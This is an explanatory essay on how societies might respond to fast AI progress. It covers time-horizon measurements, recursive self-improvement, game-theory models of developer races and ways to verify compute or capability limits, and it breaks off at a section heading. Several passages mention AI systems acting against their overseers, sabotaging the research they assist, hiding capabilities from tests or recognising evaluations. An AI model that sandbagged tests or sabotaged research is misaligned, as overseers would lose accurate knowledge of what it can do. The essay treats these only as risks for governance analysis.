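# Coordination or Mitigation: How Societies Can Respond to Rapid AI Progress

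## Rapid AI progress and the two responses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved very quickly in the 2020s, and the companies that build it now use their current systems to help make the next ones. Societies can broadly respond with coordination, which means trying to agree on how fast the technology advances and under what safeguards, or with mitigation, which means accepting the pace and preparing for the consequences. Some people doubt that rival companies and states would keep an agreement, and conclude that only mitigation is left. Whether they are right depends partly on how much preparation can protect societies and partly on whether agreements are as unlikely to hold as they think.

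The dangers of rapid AI progress range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Some researchers consider the worst of these dangers *existential risks*, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the relevant decisions rest with a few *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

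### How fast capabilities are growing

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks as quickly as they can. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

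P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

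Even people close to the measurements have trouble keeping up with them. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide means METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart, which is why the November update adds longer ones.

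METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work unattended; on tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a full day of anyone's job, because the human times come from people with little prior context, closer to a new hire than to an experienced employee, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A horizon of about two hours doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had roughly that horizon, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

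Outside analysts have found the growth rate of AI time horizons more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, notes that tasks that take a human two minutes and tasks that take thirty are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

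A larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness may not last, since the same article says newer models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates in METR's style with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, a possibility Naam discusses, but it has released less data. Still, a gap of that size is a good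 reason not to treat "27 hours" as a measure of what AI does in an office.

### AI systems that help build AI systems

Progress could speed up further through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop with three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour; more labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments; and more effort produces more capable AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the stock of computer chips stays fixed. A weak link can dampen the loop; for example, abundant AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same computers. Davidson therefore separates two claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon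 automate AI research, and that this automation would then set off an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway acceleration towards systems far beyond human ability. Davidson thinks recent evidence supports the first claim strongly and the second only moderately.

That evidence comes mainly from one company. METR spent part of the autumn of 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most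 informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at the company. Google DeepMind also found that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

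Then, at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. The newspaper uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, and a lab can rely heavily on such help while its progress stays on trend if the problems get harder at the same time. Still, the change of emphasis makes it unclear what Google now believes. AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially in at least one leading company, but outsiders cannot yet tell how general this is or how long it will last.

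The pace of AI progress matters because most human institutions cannot speed up to match it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, which together would allow the "population" of AI workers to grow 25-fold annually. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If those trends continue until AI research effort rivals the human total, the paper argues, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. As an example of how little time this could leave for decisions, it notes that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Faster progress would leave less time for both responses. If the pace doubled and stayed there, diplomats negotiating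 a treaty and engineers protecting a power grid would both have two years to prepare for the progress they had expected over four.

### Coordination, mitigation and preparation

*Coordination* means action by several rival developers or states that constrains what each builds, how fast, or under what safeguards, and that works only if enough of them take part. Examples would be a treaty capping the size of training runs or a pact among companies to withhold any model that fails certain tests. Much of the current debate is about *pacing*, which means deliberately moderating how soon developers build AI above a given capability, without necessarily halting development. One company can pace itself, but slowing the field takes several. Any agreement to coordinate also needs *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it.

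*Mitigation* is any measure that lowers the chance or harm of a bad outcome without requiring rivals to agree on the pace of development. *Preparation* is mitigation done before the danger arrives. For example, repairing software flaws before attackers find them is preparation, while restoring a hospital's computers after an attack is mitigation but not preparation. Much preparation aims at *societal resilience*, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Preparation often has to happen within an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

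"Mitigation" has a different meaning here than in climate policy, where it means cutting emissions. Cutting emissions is a shared restraint on the source of the problem, so it is closer to coordination on AI. Mitigation as used here is closer to what climate policy calls "adaptation", such as building sea walls and growing drought-resistant crops.

Judging either response requires considering its *counterfactual effect*, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If a treaty forbids something that nobody wanted to build, or a defence guards against an attack that nobody was planning, it did little to prevent harm, even if no harm followed.

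The definitions draw a cleaner line than exists in practice. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many actors must take part:

- *Unanimous* strategies need everyone, so a single defector or a small group can defeat them.
- *Majoritarian* strategies need most members of some existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, but can survive some refusals.
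- *Local* strategies need only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable and majoritarian ones workable at times, for people who have decades to spend on them.

Coordination tends towards the unanimous end of this scale and mitigation towards the local end, but each covers a wide range. The number of actors who must take part also means little without knowing how many there are in total. If only four companies can train a frontier model, a unanimous agreement needs four signatures, which is different from persuading every government on Earth. As chips get cheaper and methods spread, more groups become able to build a given system, and an agreement among the original four covers less of the danger.

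### Three hard cases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its own model for at least six weeks. A company needs nobody's consent for such a delay, so it is mitigation, and the extra weeks of safety work on that model may be worth having whatever competitors do. But the delay can slow the whole field only until a competitor catches up. Suppose company A would reach some dangerous capability in month 10 and company B in month 13. If A waits two months, the capability arrives two months later, but if A waits six, it arrives only three months later, from B. The field slows by the length of A's wait or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter, unless B waits too. If each company's restraint then depends on the other's, the delay has become coordination.

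Export controls are harder to classify. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits what Chinese developers can build and how fast. Under the definitions above, the controls count as mitigation if they lower the danger, which is open to dispute because a rival under pressure may hurry. They are not coordination among rivals, because China has not agreed to any limits and the controls do not bind American developers. The case shows that mitigation can include trying to slow a rival without its agreement. The controls also depend on allies, because companies in the Netherlands and Japan make some of the machines that chip factories need. Controls that left out those machines would be easier to get around, so the allies have to keep cooperating even though China does not take part.

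DNA-synthesis screening is a form of preparation, since it doesn't require anyone to slow down AI, but it needs nearly every supplier to take part. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If AI systems make it easier to design a pathogen, screening still blocks one route to producing it. Yet a customer whom one supplier turns away can try the next, so the protection is only about as good as the least careful supplier within reach. In Yudkowsky's terms, screening is close to a unanimous strategy. Anyone who rejects AI agreements because they need too many participants has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to screening, which may need more. One possible answer is that the number of participants matters less than what each gives up, because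 screening is a small burden for a supplier, while slowing down could make a frontier developer lose its position.

### The sceptical argument

The case for giving up on coordination can now be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each developer gains by going faster than all of them would jointly choose.
2. Nobody could check and enforce an agreement to prevent this in time.
3. The record of such agreements is poor.
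4. Preparation lowers the risk enough to be worth relying on.

Therefore societies should settle for preparation.

The first three premises are meant to rule out coordination. Without the fourth, they would give no reason to rely on mitigation instead, since it might fail too.

Shulman and Armstrong set out the first premise in an early paper on AI arms races. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor has reason to trade safety for speed. They thought the advantage of being first could be unusually large because, if AI sharply accelerated research, a state only a few months behind might end up many technological generations behind and perhaps unable to defend itself. They added that the powers most optimistic or careless about the risks would be the most likely to take the lead.

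The same paper gives two reasons for the second premise. First, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment that inspectors can look for. According to Shulman and Armstrong, AI research requires only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would mean extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers across whole countries. Second, states can impose sanctions on a country after discovering that it has broken a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions by the time others found out.

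Yudkowsky comes closest to the third premise. He argues that strategies that require unanimity do not work, and warns that history books favour the movements that succeeded over the many more that failed. Shulman and Armstrong are more cautious about what history can show. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made it look extremely unlikely. Their leaders therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of destroying the world to get a decisive weapon, and their conduct is little evidence of what leaders would do if they faced that choice.

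Two rather different sources support the fourth premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread through society slowly, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for building resilience rather than trying to keep powerful AI out of most hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects very fast change but still argues that much can be done in advance, such as building AI tools for better collective decisions and designing institutions for problems that do not yet exist. It says people cannot leave all of this to future AI systems, because some of the problems will arrive before those systems do.

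A person can hold one of these premises without giving up on agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power among the things worth working on early. Shulman and Armstrong, who did the most to state the first two premises, thought that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They suggested that the larger potential gain might help overcome the obstacles, and that early AI systems might help enforce the rules.

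## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that each AI developer gains by going faster than all of them would jointly choose. The best-known model of this incentive is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model includes little about AI beyond the temptation to trade safety for speed, which makes it easy to see what strengthens or weakens that temptation.

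### A model of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, so a careful team doesn't reduce the risk if it loses.

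A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity* towards each other. With *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

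Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra chance of disaster, ε, in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*)

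If µ is larger than *en*, every team takes full precautions. More enmity lowers the safety level because losing hurts more. More teams also lower it, because only the winner's precautions matter and each team is less likely to win. A higher µ raises the safety level, because a team gains little by taking fewer precautions when skill largely determines who wins.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if that capability is low. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can stay behind, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The leader stays ahead only if winning this way is worth no more to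 the runner-up than staying behind. That limits *s* to Δ/*e*, so a leader with a very narrow lead takes almost no precautions.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
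| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is seldom weak. When enmity and µ are both low, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. A race in which teams know no one's capability, even their own, is never more dangerous than either.

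The result about information is probably the least secure part of the model, because each team sets its safety level only once. A reader in *AI Arms Race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a lab might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their own near-term work was dangerous. Knowing how capable it was would then make the lab safer. Real developers can also watch each other and respond, which changes the effect of information considerably.

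### When the danger is large enough to deter racing

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive to race depends on the danger. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and two developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a fast winner causes one with probability *r*. The payoffs follow Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.4, so a rival's safe win is worth 0.6 to the loser.

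If both developers are careful, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.80. A developer that goes fast against a careful rival is certain to win and gets 1 − *r*. The table shows each developer's expected payoff for two levels of risk.

| Choices | Risk of 10% | Risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both fast | 0.72 | 0.56 |
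| Careful against a fast rival | 0.54 | 0.42 |

At a risk of 10%, the developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.72 when they could have had 0.80. The sceptic's premise describes this situation.

At a risk of 30%, a developer that speeds up against a careful rival lowers its own payoff from 0.80 to 0.70, so mutual care is now stable. Mutual racing is stable too, since being careful against a fast rival yields only 0.42. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or a coordination game. The game changes to this form at *r* = *e*/2, which is 20% here. Above that level, a developer has reason to go fast only if it expects its rival to.

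At a risk of 30%, being careful is the better choice for a developer if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to be careful too. At a risk of 50%, that threshold falls to 25%. A greater danger therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, provided that both sides see it.

Developers act on what they believe the risk to be, whatever its actual size. If one thinks it is 10% and the other thinks it is 30%, the optimist will go fast regardless of what the pessimist does, and the pessimist, foreseeing this, does better by going fast too. One confident developer is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Evidence that persuades the optimist could do as much good as a treaty, because an unpersuaded optimist would have a reason to break any treaty it signed.

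*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe will not restrain a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, because a catastrophe that hits everyone appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out. This holds in the two-developer example when the rival is already going fast. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *r*) and care 0.6 × (1 − *r*), so racing is better at any *r* below 1. When the rival is careful, the risk does not cancel out, because the developer's own speed creates it. The argument therefore explains why a race is hard to stop better than it explains why one starts. It is stronger if the winner takes everything, as the paper assumes, because an enmity of 1 raises the switching point in the example to 50%.

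### How people behave when a loss is shared

Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people cooperate when failure would hurt all of them. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats an influential one that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

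A member who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. At a risk of 90%, a member who paid nothing in a failed group could expect to keep €4, yet only about half of the groups facing that risk reached the target. Failure was easier to understand at a risk of 10%, where those who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. A severe risk gives people a good reason to cooperate, but they may still fail to do so.

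Uncertainty about where the danger begins can do more harm than uncertainty about how bad it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges before buying.

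Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was random, between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold was random, between 100 and 200 chips, the average group bought only 77. Nine of those ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of suffering it. In addition, 82% of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when they knew the threshold.

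The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is on course to meet it exactly, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one expensive chip raises the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which costs the student only €0.15 on average.

This reasoning predicts that cooperation will fail abruptly once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this on 500 students. When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups removed the danger completely and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. When it was somewhere between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. Even so,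 a later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, notes that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

These results are partly bad news for AI agreements. Nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system, so their position resembles the games with a wide range of possible thresholds. A treaty could set its own limit, but the parties still would not know where the danger begins, so fear of the danger would not be enough to make them comply. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when thresholds are very uncertain, agreements need separate means of enforcement, such as trade restrictions on those who stay out.

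The comparison is loose in other respects. The students had equal resources, played for small sums and gained nothing from beating each other, while frontier developers have unequal resources and compete for an enormous prize. But a handful of companies or states can monitor each other for years, agree on penalties for breaking promises, and keep talking. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results in a similar game, although it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

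In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. Unsafe choices always earned more points in the round, but each one added to the player's risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each before allowing for that risk, so the safe pair would do better on average once the risk passed about 13%. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. But each player's failure hurt only that player, so the experiment is better evidence about developers who fall behind than about disasters that harm everyone.

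### Rival states and superintelligence

States have faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong expected larger gains from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence is fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state is not an overwhelming threat. Nuclear weapons also do their main damage when used in war, whereas merely developing sufficiently advanced AI could put every country at risk, through an accident or the dominance of whoever developed it first.

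An AI agreement also faces obstacles besides the difficulty of inspecting computers. Small advances in AI bring economic and humanitarian benefits, so a government that restricts them gives up visible benefits to avoid a danger that voters can't see. A lead in AI may also matter more than a lead in nuclear weapons did. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones could still deter the earlier ones. With AI, gaps that long could be decisive.

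In the two-developer example, a larger prize raises *e* and a greater chance of an accident raises *r*. These increases have opposite effects, so it matters whether they occur together. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that they do in the case of *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They claim that a race to build it defeats its own purpose.

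Katzke and Futerman start from a belief that supporters of a race already hold, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They reason that this requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also give developers the least time to work out new methods of control. Racing also risks war, because a nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. Even a successful project would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which is a problem for anyone who wants to race in order to protect democracy.

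Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even checks on compliance that are far from perfect could therefore be good enough.

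Another of their examples points the other way. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, but that holding back leaves a 20% chance of China building it, which it considers just as bad. The United States would then build it. But China's plans may depend on what it expects the United States to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American crash programme, which a US government commission recommended in 2024, could provoke the competition it was meant to win.

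*The Manhattan Trap* has two weak points. Leaders who expect to control the winning system may not see the power it would give them as a danger. More seriously, the paper treats superintelligence as a separate project that a state can renounce while ordinary AI development continues. At present, commercial competition pushes companies to keep building more capable models, and it is unclear at what point a state would have to decide to stop.

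Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and vary the cost of the catastrophe, the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Four situations can result:

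- *Safe Harmony*: the catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- *Trust*: each state prefers to pause if the other does, but fears pausing alone.
- *Preemption*: both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

Preemption is most likely when the two developers are nearly level. A pause is more likely to be stable if the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or if there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. As confidence in the technology grows, that doubt will restrain developers less.

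Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small today but growing, because more people see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger. They cite open letters and polls, including a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. These sources reflect the views of researchers and the public, so they are only indirect evidence of what governments believe or would give up.

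### Rival companies

Companies compete mainly for profit, and a disaster would end their profits too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether the prospect of this loss is enough to slow companies down without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their business.

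If the disaster risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain pacing, in which the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety research and then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or the firms are more patient. But the firms weigh only their own lost profits against the gains from speed, so they may race at a level of risk that the rest of society would not accept.

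Secrecy is dangerous in this model because if firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use what they learn to respond to each other. Real developers also choose repeatedly, so openness about internal capabilities probably helps an agreement more than it harms it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when disaster risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give way.

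Public promises are a poor substitute for such observation. Several heads of American AI companies backed pacing in 2026, but a firm that privately planned to keep racing would also benefit from encouraging its rivals to slow down. Many of Barrett and Dannenberg's students used their pledges this way when the threshold was uncertain.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower companies would go if they chose their speed together. It models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

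The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that competition makes real labs go that fast, but it estimates how far the labs' separate and joint interests would diverge if the scenario were roughly right.

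Competing labs go faster than they would jointly choose because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each hopes to take business from the others by arriving first. Gan attributes about 65% of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for business. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Adding labs makes each one race harder, much as in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

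A common rule would have to be extremely strict to have this effect. Because computing power keeps growing, halving the share that labs devote to capability research delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22. By the paper's formula, delaying it to 69 months would require cutting that share from 50% to less than 0.1%, which is close to a halt. A lab that secretly broke such a rule could pull ahead quickly.

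If a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. Competition also makes a binding agreement harder to reach.

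## What an agreement would limit and how it could be checked

The sceptic's second premise is that nobody could check and enforce an agreement in time. Shulman and Armstrong believed this partly because AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers, which exist almost everywhere. Frontier developers now depend on data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count these chips, much as they account for uranium under nuclear agreements. How much that helps depends on what an agreement limits.

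### Possible limits

The simplest thing to limit is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the length of the run. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so 10,000 of them would take a little over nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Regulators can calculate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

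A fixed cap weakens over time because *algorithmic progress* (better methods and data) lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures this effect by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 5 × 10²³ in three years. A cap would have to fall more than 200-fold in that time to keep the same model out of reach.

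Training compute is already a poor guide to which models are the most advanced. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it reason for longer. Caputo points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that this undermines laws that treat larger training runs as the main route to more advanced AI.

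Limits on compute can slow algorithmic progress if they cover experiments as well as final training runs, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay is shorter in Gan's model, where halving the share delays the explosion by about four months. Going from 64% to 15% would therefore delay it by eight or nine months if each halving had the same effect.

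An agreement could instead limit capabilities, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. This targets the danger more directly, but a capability is harder to define than a number of operations, and developers have a reason to make their models look weak in tests. Test results are even less reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested.

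An agreement could also restrict the use of AI in AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for this work. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month wait would mean that the models doing the research have horizons about one-sixth as long as those of the newest models. This would weaken the loop of self-improvement and delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage the research they help with. A similar rule could require companies to wait before they start training each new model.

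| What the agreement limits | What inspectors need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, their speed and the length of each run | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | What every chip is doing | Safety and capability research overlap |
| Measured capability | Honest test results for unreleased models | The model already exists, and may hide what it can do |
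| AI used in AI research | Which model did which work | Companies can do the work on hidden chips |
| Waiting time between models | When each model finished training | Unused advances pile up during the wait |

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating how dangerous each company's activities are. Their example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month, which would still permit about 11% over a year. A company could then go faster when it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But nobody can measure this risk the way they can measure electricity use. Lifland and colleagues admit that relying on subjective estimates makes the rule less robust to an incompetent or malicious government.

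### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

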